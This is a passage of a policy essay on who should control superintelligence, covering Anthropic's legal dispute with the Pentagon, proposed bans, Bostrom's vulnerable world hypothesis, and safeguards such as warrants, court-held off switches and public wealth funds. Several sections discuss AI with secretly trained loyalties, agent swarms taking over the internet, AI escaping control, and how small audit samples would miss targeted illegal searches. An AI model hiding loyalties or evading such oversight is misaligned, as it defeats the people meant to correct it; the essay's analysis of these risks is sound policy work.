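The two rulings can both stand because the laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit majority found that it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure as harmless.

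Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

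Congress has not settled the dispute either. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but reporting incidents does not determine which uses are allowed.

### What "lawful" surveillance leaves open

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. If he was right, Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. But American law restricts particular ways of collecting information and has no general ban on "mass surveillance". Some methods that could cover most of the population are lawful, or their legality is disputed.

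The largest gap is for data the government buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Apps collect similar information, and data brokers sell it. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it could buy. Advisers to the director of national intelligence warned in a report released in 2023 that data for sale covered nearly everyone, and that much of it was as sensitive as information the government could once get only by targeting a particular person.

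Analysing bought data about everyone used to take too much labour for an agency. Brokers may leave out people's names, but a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office usually reveals its owner. If an analyst needed an hour to identify the owner and summarise the person's habits, friends and visits to doctors or churches, doing this for 330 million people would take 165,000 analysts a full year. An AI system could do it at a small fraction of the cost, and the agency could argue that it had broken no law because it had bought every record. This is probably the best example of what Anthropic meant by saying that the law had not anticipated AI.

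What counts as lawful also depends on who interprets the law. An agency's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and a court may not overrule them until years later, as happened with the phone-records programme. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore agrees in practice to whatever the government considers lawful at the time, unless a court intervenes.

Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans. The company allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so people in other countries could rely on neither the restriction nor American voters to protect them.

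### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to press reports. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the measures against Anthropic.

OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but said that its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The wording it first published relied heavily on existing law. After critics pointed this out, OpenAI announced an amendment that barred the intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. As written, the amendment closes much of the gap, but words like "intentional" leave room for an agency to collect information about Americans while looking for something else, as happens under Section 702.

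OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards. In an internal memo that Lin describes, Amodei dismissed the reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his view needs independent support, but outsiders cannot inspect how the safeguards work on classified networks. If OpenAI's account of the amendment is accurate, though, the Pentagon accepted a restriction from OpenAI close to one it had refused from Anthropic. That makes it harder to believe that the Pentagon found the surveillance restriction itself intolerable. It may have objected more to Anthropic's other restriction, or to a supplier that set its own terms and defended them in public.

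### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly held that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

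The military also has a practical reason to want full control. The Pentagon's negotiator said that Anthropic had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions. A commander cannot wait for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes this case and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates. The argument is stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance, because an agency that wants to analyse the records of millions of Americans can usually wait for a judge, and in many cases the law already requires it to.

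Elections also give officials less authority here than Hegseth suggested. Voters chose a president, but neither they nor Congress had voted on whether the Pentagon could use AI to analyse data it had bought about Americans.

A second view is that a company may refuse to take part in what it considers wrong. Even Thayer accepts that a company can criticise the government and decline its business. But Anthropic wanted to keep the business and attach conditions to it. If a printer refuses to produce a government's leaflets, the government can go to another printer, unless there is only one in the country, in which case the refusal gives its owner a veto over what the government can publish. Anthropic was closer to the first case, because the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Anthropic's restrictions were therefore a reasonable use of its freedom to refuse.

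But a right to refuse gives the public little lasting protection. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive could drop the rest. The Pentagon could also use a competitor's model for anything Anthropic would not allow.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Congress should set the limits by law, so that people's privacy does not depend on private negotiations between a company and the government. It still supported Anthropic in court by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The two positions are consistent, because the government should not punish a company for its opinions even if the company should not be the one setting the limits.

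A law would have advantages over a contract. It would apply to every supplier, legislators would have to debate it in public, and citizens might be able to enforce it in court. But Congress has been slow to act and has often approved the surveillance that privacy groups wanted it to restrict. It has required the Pentagon to report on its autonomous weapons policy, including any changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

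Legislation is the best permanent arrangement of the three. Until Congress acts, a company's refusal can at least draw attention to the gap in the law. Few people would have heard about this disagreement if Anthropic had quietly signed.

### Why it is only a partial guide to superintelligence

The Pentagon's conduct shows that a government may resist a private limit on surveillance even while denying any wish to cross it. This is not evidence that the Pentagon planned to watch the whole population. Courts can protect a company that refuses to remove such a limit, though not completely, since one court upheld the designation that keeps Anthropic out of defence work.

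Anthropic was one supplier among several and expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, so both sides had limited power over each other. A company that alone controlled a superintelligence would be much harder to replace. A possible early sign of this came in April, when the National Security Agency began to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos, weeks after officials had called the company a threat to national security, according to news reports that Lin cites. If the system were a superintelligence, the government might feel unable to manage without it and take it over, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests. Or the company might become strong enough to dictate terms. Either outcome could leave one side with concentrated control.

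Both sides also argued their case in court, and Anthropic kept its federal contracts while Lin's injunction was in force. This is weak evidence about how a controller would act if it could ignore a court order without losing anything.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could matter more for future systems than the contract. If the military ran a superintelligence on its own computers, the developer might not be able to see how officials used it, just as Anthropic could not see how they used Claude. A refusal trained into the system would still work unless someone removed it. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon can treat such a refusal as a reason to exclude the supplier, even if the developer is open about it and means well. Developers that want military contracts would have a reason to build systems that refuse less.

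The Pentagon still has a legitimate interest in knowing what a system will refuse to do. It said it feared that Anthropic might secretly train new limits into a later version of Claude, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned this and noted that many suppliers could do the same. The fear would be more serious with a superintelligence, because a developer that could hide refusals in the system could also secretly make it loyal to the developer.

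## The alternatives: wide access, a trusted few, or a ban

Three other arrangements might limit surveillance and mass job loss as effectively as democratic control, with fewer drawbacks. People could spread superintelligence so widely that no group controlled it, leave it to a few developers or governments they trust, or agree not to build it.

### Many holders

If many parties have systems of similar ability, anyone who tries to dominate the rest faces opponents who can detect the attempt and fight back. This has an advantage over democratic control because it does not require anyone to be trustworthy. Democratic control depends on courts and legislatures that a strong enough controller might ignore.

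The economist Kaushik Basu writes in Mint that the United States used atomic bombs in war while no other country had them, and that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had them too. He thinks the same may be true of AI, and concludes that the United States need not race ahead even if China refuses to make an agreement. He considers an "Orwellian global state" run by a handful of very rich people a more realistic outcome than rogue AI.

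The nuclear record is weaker support than it first appears. The American monopoly lasted four years, but the country dropped both bombs within a month of its first test, during a war already under way, and none after that. Bostrom also notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. The example therefore favours a small group that works hard to keep others out.

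Deterrence between states also does little to protect people from their own governments. Other countries' weapons have not stopped North Korea's government from watching its citizens closely.

Wide access would protect people more directly if they had their own systems. A woman's superintelligence could find spyware on her phone or warn her union that an employer was profiling its members. But her employer, landlord and former husband would have one too, and each could infer a lot about her from her posts and from where cameras record her. She would be safer from a single all-seeing watcher, but many more people could spy on her. The government would probably still have far more computing power than she did.

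### When anyone could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not quite a black ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, any student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have controlled the supply of glass well enough to prevent it.

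His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

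1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

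A superintelligence that anyone could run might be a black ball, for example if it told its owner how to make a deadly virus. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. If only 100 randomly chosen people had the system, the chance that they included such a person would be about 1 in 10,000. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people hold the system, and the holders may be able to check one another even if they are far fewer than everybody.

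A less extreme danger may be close. Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He was worried about agents attacking without orders, but someone with their own copy of such a model could order an attack. Since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, defenders would not have long to prepare.

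Bostrom asks what it would take to stop everyone in the apocalyptic residual. In his thought experiment, each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in every direction. AI interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station. There, a "freedom officer" reviews it and can question the wearer through the tag or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

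Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person a year, giving one to everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. At that price, a country of 330 million would pay $46 billion a year. A police force on the scale of the Stasi would cost it more than twice as much and observe far less.

Bostrom does not recommend the tag. He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

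His argument is a problem for anyone who wants wide access as a protection against surveillance. If everyone could cause a catastrophe, preventing one might require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would have the kind of power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

Sometimes monitoring the ingredients for a weapon would be enough. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed their own machine. Defenders would have superintelligence too, and might design vaccines or repair software very quickly, but a vaccine would still have to reach billions of people, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

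A company could also let everyone use a superintelligence that stayed on its computers and refused dangerous requests. The company would still control the system, because it could read people's requests and cut them off. Publishing the model would end that dependence, but anyone could then try to remove the refusals. How serious the conflict is depends mainly on whether a superintelligence could find a way to cause mass destruction with ordinary materials, and nobody knows whether such a way exists.

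Wide access would not prevent mass job loss, because competition alone would be enough to cause it. An accountant who lost her job might have a superintelligence of her own, but so would her former clients, and they would pay her no more for its work than it cost to run. Most of the income would go to people who owned chips, land and energy.

### A trusted few

People who would rather trust a few careful developers usually assume that somebody will build a superintelligence anyway. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of that time for testing, while one with a rival close behind may feel unable to. With fewer holders, it is also less likely that one of them wants to destroy civilisation.

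Others place their trust in countries and think democracies should build superintelligence first. If an autocracy did, its citizens would have no independent courts or free elections to limit how the government used it, and foreigners might be unable to resist it either. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, President Trump says, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He thinks the only safeguard America needs is a "strong and smart" president. His former AI adviser David Sacks told developers that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they would face huge legal liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

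Liability is more dependable than good character because it gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful. But it works only while courts can make the company pay damages, and it does more to prevent accidents than to restrain ambition. A company that sold surveillance to its own government might profit without breaking any law, and one that replaced its staff with AI would usually be acting legally.

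Good character is hard to verify. Before anyone has a superintelligence, an honest developer and an ambitious one both need investors, staff and permits, so both have reason to behave well. Years of good conduct are therefore weak evidence of what either would do once they no longer needed them. Evaluators can test a model in thousands of situations, but they can't test its owner by giving them sole control of a superintelligence.

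Good character is also hard to pass on. If each new leader has a 90 per cent chance of being decent, the chance that five in a row are decent is 59 per cent, and for ten it is 35 per cent. Voters choose bad leaders too, but they can normally remove them, whereas a bad leader with a superintelligence might make sure that nobody ever replaced him. Even if every leader were good, everyone else would still live under domination.

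Some of the people who would be trusted are asking for checks on themselves. The Straits Times reports that Amodei called in September for outside scrutiny of AI companies, safety standards shared by democratic governments, and negotiations with authoritarian powers. In November he set out principles for legislation that included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Sacks suspects "regulatory capture", in which established companies support rules that hold back newer rivals. His suspicion is reasonable, but it is a better argument for having legislators write the rules themselves than for having no rules.

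The case for trusting democracies is stronger, because voters can replace a government. But this is only a reason for a democracy to be ahead, and a government that wins the race may escape its own voters' control. Oversight would also take time. A six-week review would use up about 15 per cent of a nine-month lead, which a country could probably accept. The same review would use up more than two-thirds of a two-month lead.

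### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers would build it safely and keep it controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory explains in Asia Times that the statement asks for a global ban, whereas a 2023 open letter asked for a temporary pause. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement, the loss of civil liberties and human extinction among the dangers.

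Neither condition settles who would be in control. Scientists might agree that a system was perfectly controllable even if a single company controlled it. Public buy-in comes closer, but the statement does not define it, so a referendum, a vote in parliament or a favourable opinion poll might count. Agreeing to the building of a superintelligence also does not give people any say over its later use.

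In September 2026 legislators in two countries proposed bans. The British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The bill was unlikely to make much progress beyond its second reading, due on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

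The American bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress.

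The two bills define superintelligence differently. The British definition, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to subvert or displace "relevant human authorities". This definition suits the fear that AI will escape control better than the fear of an obedient system, because ministers could argue that a superintelligence under their command did not threaten national security.

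The American definition covers AI that outperforms people "across most domains", regardless of whom it obeys, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might have covered some models already on sale. The later wording defines the target more clearly, but it would let companies build AI only about as capable as people after the pause ended, if the new department approved.

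A ban would leave much of the surveillance and mass job loss possible, since both could begin without a superintelligence. It would therefore have to come with surveillance law and some way of sharing income.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams reports some of the replies. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban, and said Congress could not wait until 2027. Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass both, along with a national moratorium on data centres. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China, so that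 democratic government, rather than the industry, would set the agenda.

The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein sees no risk that superintelligence is coming, and thinks the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. If she is right, a ban would prohibit something nobody can build and leave existing surveillance tools with their current owners.

### Lost benefits and rival states

A ban on superintelligence could lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million preventable deaths. That proportion is only a guess, and specialised AI might produce many of the same cures. The Future of Life Institute itself hopes that AI tools will help solve the world's most pressing problems. Still, the possible deaths make a permanent ban harder to defend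 than one with conditions for ending it, though a condition such as broad scientific consensus might take decades to meet.

The usual political objection to a ban is that other countries would keep developing superintelligence. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned in September that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Supporters of a ban partly agree. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says in Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* that only international agreements, not national laws, can stop other countries from building superintelligence. Both bills would therefore commit their governments to seeking a global treaty. Sanders has asked Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate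 one, citing the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent, according to Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence*. Trump, however, told the United Nations that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

Basu uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why a pause or ban may fail. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. Whether the dilemma applies to superintelligence depends on what rulers expect. Rulers who think the system would escape everyone's control have reason to stop even if their rivals do not. But if they think it would obey them, they expect an enormous prize for building it first. The prospect of an obedient superintelligence therefore gives citizens a reason to want a ban but also tempts rulers to break it, so a treaty would need inspections that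 could catch them.

### Inspecting chips instead of people

Enforcing a ban could require the surveillance it was meant to prevent, depending on what it takes to build a superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from common materials such as glass and a battery, and a ban on it would lead to police raids and networks of informers. Real nuclear bombs need rare material, so inspectors can concentrate on reactors and enrichment plants.

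Frontier AI is currently more like the real bomb. If 100,000 advanced chips each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. That much demand would be difficult to hide from the electricity company. Few factories can make the chips, so governments could also keep a register of where the chips go.

Some proposals already take this approach. A U.S. Senate bill that Sanders introduced in March, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The British bill would let the government monitor "precursors", meaning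 resources that could contribute to a superintelligence.

Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without reading anybody's messages. To find out whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, they would also need to know roughly what the chips were doing. Companies and armies would resist this because it could expose their secrets, but it would intrude very little on most people's private lives.

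A ban would become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the computing power a given system needs. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years. Those would fit in an ordinary office building, and inspectors would have thousands of such buildings to search. To avoid this, a ban would have to restrict research on algorithms too. Bostrom describes what a ban on nuclear physics might have involved, including closed university departments, security checks and students who worked out the secret for themselves. A ban on superintelligence could therefore begin with little surveillance of people but need more each year, so it would work better as a way to gain time than as a permanent measure.

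### What can be combined with democratic control

A ban is the easiest of the three to combine with democratic control, since an elected legislature can impose it and later decide whether to lift it. The delay would be most useful if the public also had to decide who would control a superintelligence, and how to remove them, before anyone could build it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Burnham's alternative to a ban, a planned international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He says elected governments should shape the technology's future, but the principle, like a ban on its own, does not specify which humans would have control.

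The public could also put a trusted few in charge, as it does with central bankers, if it could inspect their work and dismiss them. Nobody would then have to depend on their good character. This arrangement would be impossible if their power were permanent, because the public could not dismiss them.

Wide access is compatible with democratic control if the public decides how wide it is. Voters could let everyone use a superintelligence for most purposes and require a licence for the most dangerous ones. But if they let someone publish an unrestricted model, they could not recall the copies if they later changed their minds. Voters who are unsure therefore have a good reason to start with limited access and widen it later.

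## What democratic control could consist of

Democratic control of a superintelligence would consist of laws, offices and technical controls, and a determined controller could find gaps in any of them. Many of the proposals come from Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei runs a company that such rules would restrain, and he worries that it isn't safe for either companies or governments to have full control of AI.

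### Warrants and bought data

Police usually need a warrant to enter a house because entering it is the intrusion. If the government already holds records on everyone, the intrusion comes later, when somebody analyses them. A warrant for AI analysis would therefore have to cover the question an official asks the system. An agent who wanted a profile of a woman would first have to show a judge some evidence against her.

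The rule would fail if it applied only to named people, because an agency could, without naming anyone, ask for a list of the thousand people in Ohio most likely to organise a strike. The law would also have to forbid searches of the whole population, or allow them only in emergencies such as an imminent attack.

The European Union already has a narrow version of this safeguard. Under its AI Act, police can use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, and only with approval from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start immediately and apply for approval within 24 hours. But the act exempts national security, so an intelligence agency could avoid the requirement.

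Requiring a human judge to approve each search would limit the number of searches. If 1,000 judges each considered ten applications a day, they could review about 2.5 million a year, enough to cover less than 1 per cent of the people in a country of 330 million. But judges can be too willing to approve applications. The secret court that oversees American foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, although it made the government change others.

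Amodei wants to close the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data and analyse it in bulk, though he does not propose warrants for AI analysis. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a court order for much of this data, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana restricted such purchases in 2025, but only by its own state and local agencies. A ban on buying data would also need to cover conclusions drawn from it. Otherwise a data broker could run the analysis and sell the government a list of likely protesters.

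### Orders that machines refuse

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, and train those that do AI research to refuse to build secret loyalties into other systems. This would restore some of the protection that human officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. However, the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic gives military suppliers a reason to train their systems to refuse less often.

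Leaders could get around this safeguard without breaking the law, because a system that obeys the law can still carry out harmful instructions that the law allows. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system then carries out unethical but legal instructions, some of which later make a coup possible. In another scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI that puts his directives first and makes only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

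Weapons need stricter rules because a mistake or an abuse can kill people before a court hears about it. Amodei wants fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This could mean giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch, training the weapons to seek out legitimate authority, or both. He would also ban soldiers, and ideally police, from using these weapons against people in their own country.

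An off switch is useless if a commander can cut the connection to it. To prevent this, the weapons could be designed to stop working unless a court renewed its permission every day. But an enemy could then disable the weapons by jamming the court's signal, so the design suits machines stationed at home better than those at a foreign front. A president might also claim that protesters were foreign fighters, so someone outside his command would have to decide whether they were.

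No American court has such a switch today. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

### More than one system

Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of an army's machines, a secret loyalty in one supplier's systems would affect only a quarter of the machines. That might still be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when their leaders could stop other forces from intervening. Using several suppliers also does little to restrain a president whom all the machines obey.

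The people who oversee the government need capable AI systems too. *Liberty by Design* argues that better laws alone could not control an executive branch with superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to extend their oversight while humans stay in charge.

Suppose an agency's AI makes 10 million searches a day and 100 human inspectors check 50 each, for a total of 5,000, or 0.05 per cent. If they chose the searches at random, they would detect widespread abuse, because if 1 per cent of all searches were illegal, their sample would contain about 50 of them. But if officials used the AI for only 100 illegal searches that day, all targeting journalists, the inspectors would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any of them. Inspectors with a superintelligence could check all 10 million, provided that the agency did not also control the inspectors' system.

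Amodei proposes a similar protection for individuals, under which anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. He suggests basing this on existing guarantees such as the right to a lawyer. A small business in a tax dispute could then examine the government's claims as thoroughly as the tax office had prepared them. The right would also need to cover computing power, because a tax office that ran a thousand copies for a month would easily outwork a business that could afford one copy for an hour. The right would not help people who never find out that the government is watching them.

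### Paying people whose work has lost its value

Wage insurance pays people who move to worse-paid jobs some or all of the difference in wages. In Amodei's version, a programmer who earned $90,000 and now earns $60,000 as a teacher would receive the missing $30,000. The United States has tried a smaller version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half of the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, but stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

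Wage insurance suits an economy in which displaced people can still find other work, and it would pay nothing to someone who found no job. If wages fell from $30 an hour to $2, the insurance would have to pay $28 for every hour worked, and employers could offer even less because the government would make up the difference.

A basic income would go to everyone, with or without a job. Amodei suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains, the profit from selling assets. Owners can postpone a capital gains tax by not selling. The founder of an AI company could live on loans secured by his shares and owe nothing on their rise in value, so a company tax would be harder for him to avoid.

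Iran came close to a universal income in 2010, when it began paying most of its people 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade while inflation destroyed most of its value. A law linking the payment to prices would have prevented this, though a government could repeal such a law.

Universal capital accounts, another of Amodei's suggestions, would give each person investments. A government would find it harder to take these away than to cut a benefit. The United States has begun something similar, with a $1,000 deposit for each child born between 2025 and 2028. At 5 per cent growth a year after inflation, that deposit becomes about $2,400 by the time the child is 18. At the same rate of return, an account would need to hold $240,000 to pay out $12,000 a year. Accounts would therefore have to start far larger to replace a wage,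 and adults who lost their jobs soon would need money in theirs immediately.

### How large a public stake would have to be

A public wealth fund would own shares on everyone's behalf. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed such a fund in a bill that has not become law. The largest American AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in stock, according to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?* (2026). The fund would at first pay dividends to all Americans and later also support services such as health care and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026).

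Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, cites a value of $7 trillion for the stake, which makes the companies worth about $14 trillion. Norway's rule is to spend about 3 per cent of its oil fund each year, so that the fund lasts. Under the same rule, $7 trillion would provide $210 billion a year, or about $810 for each of the 258 million adults counted in the 2020 United States census.

The table shows what share of the companies the public would need to own to fund larger payments. A figure over 100 per cent means that owning all of them would not be enough.

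| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost per year | Stake needed if the fund pays out 3% | Stake needed if it pays out 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $258 billion | 62% | 37% |
| $2,000 | $517 billion | 123% | 74% |
| $12,000 | $3.1 trillion | 738% | 443% |

So at current values, the fund could pay about as much as Alaska's, which pays $1,000 to $2,000 a year according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. The companies would have to become about 15 times as valuable for a 50 per cent stake to provide $12,000 a year at the 3 per cent rate. That could happen if they came to do most of the economy's work, which is also when people would most need the money. Until then, the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments, because fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends.

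Sanders also wants the public to be able to use the stake to block decisions that harm Americans. Norway's fund is a poor model for this because it invests only abroad and limits itself to a small share of each company. If the government held half the shares in an AI company, whoever cast its votes could greatly influence the company's systems. The fund could therefore concentrate control if that person were the president.

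Critics also worry about the government's incentives as a shareholder. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the government would have a reason to make sure the companies never failed. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may welcome a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Those benefits would depend on keeping the shareholder and the regulator separate, because a ministry that both collected the dividends and regulated surveillance would reduce its own budget whenever its restrictions lowered the companies' profits.

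A windfall clause would leave ownership unchanged and rely on a company's promise to share its profits. Suppose a company had promised 20 per cent of any profits above 1 per cent of world output, and its profits reached 5 per cent of world output. At today's output it would owe about $900 billion a year, or roughly $110 for each person in the world. That would matter greatly to a poor family but would not replace an American wage.

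In 2019 OpenAI adopted a related rule, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and said anything beyond that would go to its nonprofit parent. It removed the limit when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had come close to it. A windfall clause would therefore need an independent party with the right to sue if the company tried to drop it.

### Licences, auditors and evaluators

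Amodei compares advanced AI to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve before they carry passengers. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

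These tests would do little about surveillance or job loss. A system that profiled every citizen exactly as its owner wished could pass all four. Amodei deliberately limits the power to block models to the dangers these tests cover, and asks for protection against political favouritism, because a government could otherwise deny licences to companies that displeased it. A test for surveillance would carry the same risk, so regulating what officials and companies may do with a system might be safer than refusing it a licence. Licensing could also miss a superintelligence that its owner used only internally.

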